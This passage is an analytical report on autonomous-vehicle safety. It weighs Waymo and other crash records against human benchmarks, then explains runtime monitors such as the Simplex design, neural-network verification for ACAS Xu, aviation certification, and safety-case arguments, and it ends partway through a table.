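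The San Francisco result deserves more weight because it rests on 25 crashes. The 35% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo (2025) notes that California's police data systematically leave out crashes that cause only property damage. Consistent with this, injury crashes in the IIHS study make up 53% of the human total in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting accounts for some of the gap. The human rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly on San Francisco's denser streets. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's San Francisco rate was 76% lower than the human rate, but that figure rests on only five crashes.

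In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, but chance could explain that difference. The study found no evidence of an improvement for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer than human drivers to 3.7 times as many.

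### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's published record is much longer, with 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to the end of June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
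| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Waymo builds its human benchmark from state police records and mileage estimates for the counts of crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, it also multiplies the human injury count by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It doesn't adjust the counts for serious injuries or for crashes that deploy airbags. Waymo thinks human drivers probably fail to report some of those crashes too, which would make the comparison slightly favour the humans.

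Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with standard methods for counts of rare events. For three crashes, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99% for serious crashes and between about 79% and 85% for injury crashes of any severity. These ranges account only for chance variation in the crash counts, and the benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty.

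In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or 1.87 after correcting for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap, a factor of 3.6, presumably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busiest streets and from the wider area covered by the IIHS figure. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure. The true reduction is probably between the two, since the IIHS area is too broad and Waymo's weighting depends on estimates of how much people drive in each small part of the city.

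Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Against drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The study is not fully independent, since Waymo also supplied the mileage, but claims have different weaknesses from police records and lead to a similar conclusion.

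Waymo's totals combine every software version since driverless service began. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the period to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles in total, so the figures have barely changed. But a running total is slow to reveal a problem. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Separate quarterly figures would be noisier but would show a problem sooner.

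### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to get a significant result for deaths, so it does not report them as a separate category. News reports describe at least three deaths in crashes involving its driverless cars.

The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a human-driven SUV ran into them at high speed. One person died and five were injured in the six-car pile-up, according to *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

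In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. A former Waymo adviser quoted in Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* said the company was "apparently not at fault". According to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit a man in Dallas in August 2026, and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

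Waymo's published figures include two of the three deaths but not the one in Dallas, because they end in June and do not cover that city. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 42% chance of two or fewer. Two deaths are therefore no evidence that Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than average. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads and counts each death once, whereas Waymo's two include any fatal crash its cars were part of.

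Waymo's rates by city imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Two of the three were probably these fatal crashes. A 95% reduction in serious crashes is impressive, but it does not show that deaths have fallen by the same percentage.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo has nearly eliminated some kinds of injury crash but only halved others. Over the 271.3 million miles, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

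Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In most of them, someone else hit the Waymo. Another vehicle hit it from behind in 48 crashes, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, someone hit a moving Waymo.

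A car can help cause a crash even when another vehicle hits it, for example by braking for an emergency vehicle that isn't there. Understanding AI found a few crashes that might fit this description. If this were common, other drivers would hit Waymos more often than they hit human-driven cars, but the rear-end figures suggest that they hit Waymos less often.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, which is a more serious gap. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet approved for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the company's benchmark method excludes it. The exclusion is consistent,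 since police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, but it could favour Waymo if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### Jang's comparison of crash types

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it can include operators that don't disclose their mileage. For example, if 10% of crashes with human drivers involved a single vehicle but only 3% of driverless ones did, that difference would be visible without knowing how far anyone drove.

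Jang collected records of 2,450 crashes from the federal files and had a language model sort their descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the comparison with human drivers. Because the federal order covers many trivial contacts, Jang repeated the analysis with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only results that held under all of them.

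Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Across the whole population of human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition.

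A smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate. If a fleet's rear-end crashes doubled, its share of single-vehicle crashes would fall even if it had become no better at avoiding single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's mileage data do show that its rates of both single-vehicle and intersection crashes have fallen steeply. For the other companies, Jang's result is suggestive at best.

The finding on turns is also less secure. The language model matched the official crash type in 74% of the cases where Jang could check it, but the federal data provide no direct check for turning crashes. The model would have to miss more than half of them to explain the result, which is possible but unlikely. Another weakness is that the operators write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had done the hitting, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because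 of how the company had framed the crashes. Jang therefore used the damage fields for the rear-end comparison.

Two features of the federal data could mislead other researchers. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returns almost only Waymo crashes. Companies also often tow a car that could still drive, because its sensors need recalibration. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, driverless cars appear to have ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes, but that excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle count.

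### Empty cars

A driverless car has no driver to injure and often carries no passengers. In the IIHS study, the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Six of those 31 crashes involved more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard.

Jang measured how much empty driverless cars distort comparisons of crash severity. Somebody was injured in 65.6% of the more serious crashes of human-driven cars and 28.1% of those of driverless cars, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raises the second figure to 43.8% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference. The correction isn't perfect, since a car carrying a passenger may take different routes at different times from one returning to its depot.

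The same numbers allow a rough test of Waymo's headline figure. If the empty cars had carried people and injured somebody as often as the occupied ones did, injury crashes would rise by a factor of 43.8/28.1, or 1.56, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 72%. Airbag deployments are a better check because, according to Waymo, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%, so empty cars account for only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

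Whether fewer injuries from empty cars should count as a benefit depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. A city's residents benefit as much when an injury is avoided because the car is empty as when the software prevents it. But empty miles also add traffic, as Teoh and colleagues point out. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before it caused as many injury crashes. If its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, however, all of its crashes are additional.

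### Tesla

Tesla needs separate treatment because it has two very different products on the road. Millions of customers' cars have its driver assistance, including the version sold as Full Self-Driving, and the company also runs a much smaller robotaxi service.

Tesla has long published the average distance its cars travel between crashes with driver assistance on, and compares it with a much shorter distance for US drivers in general. The comparison cannot isolate the software's effect, because the Tesla figure reflects the software and the driver together. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and in the Swiss Re claims data, drivers of recent models appear to have perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall. If the company counts only crashes that trigger an airbag while the national figure includes minor ones, the gap widens further.

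Road type alone can produce a large difference between crash rates with driver assistance on and off. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, and that driver assistance has no effect. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, they will have 1.3 crashes per million miles with it on. If they do only 30% of their other driving there, they will have 3.1 with it off. A useless system would appear to prevent 58% of crashes. These numbers are invented, but the same bias affects any system that people switch on mainly where driving is easy.

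The federal crash reports can't supply the missing rate either. They include a crash if driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of it. Companies with more cars on the road report more crashes, as Chen and colleagues note in the case of Waymo and Cruise. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The reports can reveal patterns worth investigating, but they aren't a basis for ranking manufacturers.

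The record for Tesla's robotaxis is even more limited. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026. Tesla redacts nearly everything else, including the description of each crash, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can judge whether the car was at fault.

How reassuring those months are depends on the fleet's mileage, which Tesla does not break down in a usable way. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with two crashes would need to have driven about 1.9 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Even that result would not establish how the software performs without employees in the car, because they were present for much of the period.

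### Trucks, mines and Chinese robotaxis

The federal order applies to driverless trucks on public roads as well as to cars, so their operators must report crashes. But the trucks, like the robotaxis of companies other than Waymo, have driven too few miles to show how safe they are. Waymo's record is a poor substitute, because the trucks spend most of their time at motorway speed and carry far more energy into a collision. A fair comparison would be with human truck drivers on the same routes, with similar loads and at similar times of night.

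*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the US industry had 5.4 incidents causing injury or property damage per million automated miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. These rates are rough because researchers have to infer the industry's total mileage. The paper divides Waymo's total of about 170 million miles by Waymo's share of the industry, which might be 49% or 68%, giving an industry total of 347 million or 250 million miles. Some of the apparent improvement may also be due to NHTSA raising its reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025.

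Haul trucks in mines fall outside the order because they don't use public roads. Mines tend to measure injuries against hours worked, which becomes misleading when they automate. Suppose a mine with 1,000 workers has ten injuries a year, two of them among its 300 truck drivers. If it replaces the drivers and nothing else changes, it will have eight injuries among 700 workers. The rate per worker rises by 14%, even though fewer people get hurt. A useful record would measure collisions per mile or per tonne moved, and compare automated trucks with crewed ones at the same site.

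China has the largest gap between miles driven and crash data published. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than twice the distance in the IIHS study. The Chinese government publishes no crash data for such services, according to Understanding AI. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newsletter that censors also remove the public's posts showing automated cars crashing. Outsiders therefore learn only of events too conspicuous to hide, such as the one in April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

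### Objections to the Waymo record

Quartz (2026) reports two objections from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to measure. With 183 crashes against about 1,000 expected, small numbers are no longer a good reason to doubt the reduction in injuries, but there is still too little data to draw conclusions about deaths, or about any single city where the fleet is new.

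Differences in speed limits are harder to rule out as an explanation for Waymo's advantage in serious crashes. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with about 20% of human crashes, even with freeways excluded. No one has published mileage by speed limit, so these percentages don't prove that Waymo drives on slower roads than people do. But if it does, part of its advantage comes from where it drives. Weighting the benchmark by neighbourhood corrects for this only partly, because a fast main road and a quiet side street can be in the same neighbourhood. The figures also provide no evidence that Waymo is safe at 65 mph, because it leaves out freeways until it has enough miles there.

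Another complaint is that the human average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for judging its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable. A very good driver might match Waymo, but would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet safe.

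Waymo's record is no reason to assume that other companies' cars perform similarly. In 2023, Waymo had 16 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers considered possibly reportable, in 9.1 million miles. Cruise had 38 before it stopped operating in October. The researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they did not have its mileage, but it would have had to drive almost 22 million miles that year to match Waymo's rate.

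Finally, Waymo has an interest in the result and supplies much of the data. The law requires it to report crashes, NHTSA can investigate omissions, and anyone can download the files behind the published figures. But Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS study had to rely on that mileage too. If Waymo had overstated its distance by 10%, the IIHS reduction would fall only from 68% to 65%, and erasing the difference would take a threefold overstatement. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every operator, broken down by place and by whether anyone was supervising the car. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand, as they did, will become impractical as the fleets grow.

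## Proofs and monitors that bound a learned controller

It takes hundreds of millions of miles to build a useful crash record, and a human supervisor often has too little time to act at high speed. Engineers can rely less on both by adding a simpler component that takes control before the vehicle gets into a situation it cannot escape. This component has an easier job than the learned system, which needs judgement for tasks such as merging into heavy traffic. The simpler component can use a few lines of arithmetic to check whether a car can stop within 80 metres.

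### The Simplex design

The classic version of this idea is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

- The complex controller drives the vehicle in normal operation. It can be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
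- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop. Engineers usually verify it in advance.
- The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe.
- The switch passes on either the complex controller's command or the backup's.

Many times a second, the system applies a rule with four steps:

1. Take the command that the complex controller proposes.
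2. Predict the vehicle's state after following that command for one time step.
3. Predict what would happen if the backup took over from there.
4. Allow the command if the backup would keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, switch to the backup now.

If the backup can keep the vehicle safe at the start, this rule ensures that it always can. The switch allows a command only if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over while there is still time.

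The argument holds for any complex controller, so developers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof. With road testing, each update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller, because a car whose backup braked hard every few minutes would be useless even if it never hit anything.

### Why the switch must happen early

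A vehicle can be doomed before it has broken any safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy the safety limits now, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep satisfying them. For a car at speed v and distance d from a stationary obstacle, with braking deceleration a, the two conditions are:

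admissible: d > 0

recoverable: d ≥ v²/2a

At 30 m/s (67 mph), with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 75 metres away to brake, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car travels six metres before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at about 19 mph.

The monitor must also allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the controller could be accelerating at 2 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels 3 metres before the next check and 6 metres while the brakes build up force. It then needs 76 metres to stop from its slightly higher speed, so the monitor must switch when the obstacle is about 85 metres away. The following-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same structure.

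Most vehicles have too many variables for such a simple formula. Engineers can sometimes calculate the recoverable states in advance, but the result is often overcautious, and the calculation can be impossible for complicated machines. They can instead simulate the backup's path during operation, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes the second approach for autonomous vehicles. Its monitor calculates every position the vehicle could reach over a short period and switches to the backup if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

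Engineers don't always have to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network that proposes an escape plan at every step. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle can follow the last one that passed. In simulated groups of F-16 fighters, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

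Switching can also be abrupt. Some systems instead change the command only as much as safety requires, for example by blocking further acceleration before braking becomes necessary. This gives passengers a smoother ride but takes more computing.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to prevent F-16s from flying into the ground. The complex controller is the human pilot, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The design does not depend on the pilot being human, so it is also a useful model for limiting a neural network.

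In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger but had no way to fly the student's aircraft.

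Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, perhaps because its page is older. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the backup works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often it activates unnecessarily.

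The designers took that second problem seriously. Hobbs and colleagues report that the collision-avoidance system had to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. One pilot's warning helps explain why preventing collisions came last. A single unnecessary pull-up, the pilot said, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

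To decide how late Auto GCAS should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 310 metres in that time. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

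### What Katz and colleagues proved

A monitor treats the neural network as a black box, but some researchers have tried to prove that the network itself behaves correctly. Much of this work uses an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which engineers are developing to improve on the system large airliners carry now.

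ACAS Xu originally used a table to look up whether the aircraft should turn. The table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

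Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so a dangerous input could lie between those tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program meant to check every input in a range at once. The program searches for an input that violates a stated property, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

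The search is difficult because each network has 300 nodes that output zero or their input, whichever is larger. If the nodes that output zero were known, the rest would be a standard problem in linear algebra. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying the choice for each node until it is needed. Fixing about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

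Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never advise carrying on | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Keep the score for carrying on within a set limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks; ran out of time on 4 |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
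| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation after advice to turn weakly left | Carry on or keep turning weakly left | Found a violation in the one network tested |

The check in the second row took about 110 hours of computing. The violation in the last row matched a discrepancy that developers had already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its results are not quite strict mathematical proofs.

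### What later verification reached

Verification has since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 and found violations for 47.

The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked for such networks are much narrower. A typical one is that the network keeps the same label for a particular picture if every pixel changes slightly. Even on small images, the best program settled only 38 of 60 questions in a set the organisers had chosen to be difficult. The object-detection test used a simplified network and pictures only 52 pixels square. One of the leading verification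 programs gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, although the winner gave only one.

The main obstacle to proofs for cars is that engineers can't write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so they have no complete property to prove. Faster computers won't change this. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem when another aircraft is directly ahead, because distance and angle are among its inputs and engineers can use them to specify what it should do.

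Even for ACAS Xu, correct advice at one moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters, in which the network gives new advice every second as the aircraft move. They simplified the system's task by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether an encounter could lead to it.

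Within about a minute, they found encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. In one encounter, an aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path. A version of the system that rounds its inputs was provably safe if the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but not at 950 to 1,000. The system is meant to work at speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second.

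Simulation alone could easily have missed some of these cases. In Bak and Tran's random simulations, a near-collision occurred only about once in 21 million encounters when the aircraft started at different heights. The result shows that a developer could prove dozens of sensible properties of a network and still have a system that causes collisions. It applies to an early prototype and is not evidence that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe.

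### Where the guarantees fail

A proof about a monitor covers a mathematical model of the vehicle, and the real vehicle may behave differently. The monitor in the braking example switches at 85 metres, a distance calculated for a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Engineers could assume 4 m/s² all the time, but the monitor would have to switch at 123 metres and would often interrupt safe driving on dry roads.

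The monitor also needs data on where the obstacles are. Terrain doesn't move, so Auto GCAS can compare the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map. A car's monitor may have to rely on the same learned perception software as the controller it is supposed to limit. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but predicted for several seconds that she would stay out of the car's path. A monitor using that prediction would have let the car continue. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites uncertain perception as one reason to limit a learned controller's authority, but such perception also weakens any monitor that depends on it.

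The usual way to keep a monitor from missing the same obstacles as the main system is to give it its own sensors. Suppose the main system misses one obstacle in 10,000, and a separate radar misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's misses happen in conditions that also blind the radar, both miss about one in 92,000. The radar still reduces misses by a factor of about nine, but not by the factor of 100 that independence would give.

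A sensitive monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it checks for danger ten times a second and wrongly detects an emergency once in ten million checks. It would then raise one false alarm every 278 hours. If real emergencies happen once in 10,000 hours, there would be 36 false alarms for each real one, and each could make the car brake hard in front of a driver following too closely. Requiring three detections in a row would remove many brief errors, but at 30 m/s the car would travel another six metres before braking. Uber added a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was also concerned about false alarms.

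Redundancy involves a similar compromise. Letting either of two monitors apply the brakes means the car misses fewer hazards but has roughly twice as many false alarms, while requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. The monitor and backup also need protection from failures. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee is lost if an operating system crash stops the monitor or backup. Running them on a separate computer with its own power supply would help.

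Finally, the backup must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. However, a circling aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland took over. It had minutes to act and a runway within reach, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots were conscious but chose to let it finish because of the cloud, ice and mountains.

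Driving more slowly reduces several of these problems. At 15 m/s instead of 30, the monitor in the braking example can brake as late as 24 metres from the obstacle instead of 85, so the sensors need less range. If the road is wetter than the monitor assumes, the car hits the obstacle at about 20 mph instead of 39. Slower driving makes most errors less harmful, but it doesn't help if the monitor never detects the obstacle.

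### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators normally expect a manufacturer to trace what its software does back to written requirements. This works poorly for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its training data. The US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledges in *Technical Discipline* that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning.

With Simplex, the manufacturer can get around the problem by concentrating its evidence on the monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a near-term route to certification and note that ASTM has published a standard for such designs in unmanned aircraft. Simplex is less useful for a component that interprets camera images, unless the monitor can check the result another way.

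The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA in drafting general rules. Its scale for AI differs from the SAE levels for cars. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can make decisions and act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human involvement in real time. On 10 November 2025, EASA (2026) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover only Levels 1 and 2 and leave for later reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones that beat human champions.

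EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Its paper for a September 2026 conference lists the first proposal but not the second. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance that it says extends to reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations with no person present. The guidance is exploratory, so manufacturers can't yet rely on it as a route to approval.

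The FAA prefers to work case by case. Its roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap as suggesting that systems that keep learning may need new regulations, such as repeated certification. The FAA also wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft, which need less assurance than scheduled passenger flights. The X-62A trials followed a similar approach.

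The FAA's June report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance. Its July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), examines how a developer might justify a learned system for lining an aircraft up with a runway, at the assurance level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The July report states that it is not FAA policy.

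An industry standard could give both regulators a common basis. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date for publishing joint guidelines on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. The committee responsible for the guidelines began work in 2019. On 28 September 2026, FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft certification policies at all, so a US manufacturer with a learned flight system still had to negotiate much of the evidence with the regulator.

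## The safety case: arguing that a machine is safe enough

A mileage record, a trained supervisor and a proof about a monitor each cover only some of the ways a vehicle can cause harm. A safety case is a document, or more often a linked set of documents, in which a developer combines such evidence into one argument. Other dangerous industries used safety cases long before car developers did. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

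### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver. The stated conditions define what the claim covers, including the roads, speeds, weather, software version and maintenance schedule. Sub-claims divide the top claim into statements small enough to test, and the argument explains why the top claim follows if they are all true. Test results, proofs and crash records are the evidence for the lowest sub-claims.

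A good case also records doubts, which engineers call defeaters. Some come from evidence that a claim is false, such as a crash. Others are about whether the evidence supports the claim. If a developer learns that its test drivers knew where every obstacle would be, the claim about their alertness may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a notation developed at the University of York. The drawing makes missing steps easier to find and shows how many claims must all be true. When a top claim depends on 20 sub-claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer should be about 82% sure of the top claim if the doubts are independent. If they aren't, that figure could be as low as 80%.

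### A worked case for closed freeway lanes

No amount of evidence could show that a vehicle will never enter a closed freeway lane, so the developer needs a claim with a limit and conditions. For example, the developer might claim that a fleet running software version 12 enters a closed lane less than once a year when driving on freeways in two named counties, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 65 mph. The case must also define a closed lane, including whether three cones left behind by a road crew count as a closure. Engineers who decide this after an incident will be tempted to choose the convenient answer.

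As an invented example, suppose the fleet's routes have 10,000 closures a month. One entry a year is then one in 120,000 closures. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than this, the fleet would have to handle about 360,000 closures without an entry, which would take three years. The developer therefore divides the claim into parts that it can test sooner.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Findings that would defeat it |
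|---|---|---|
| The company's map lists 95% of closures before a car arrives, and cars avoid those | A comparison of the map with closures that survey vehicles found | Emergency closures that reach the map hours late |
| The car recognises an unlisted closure in time to stop or change lanes | Track tests and recordings of real closures, at night and in rain as well as by day | A missed closure of a kind that the training data lacked |
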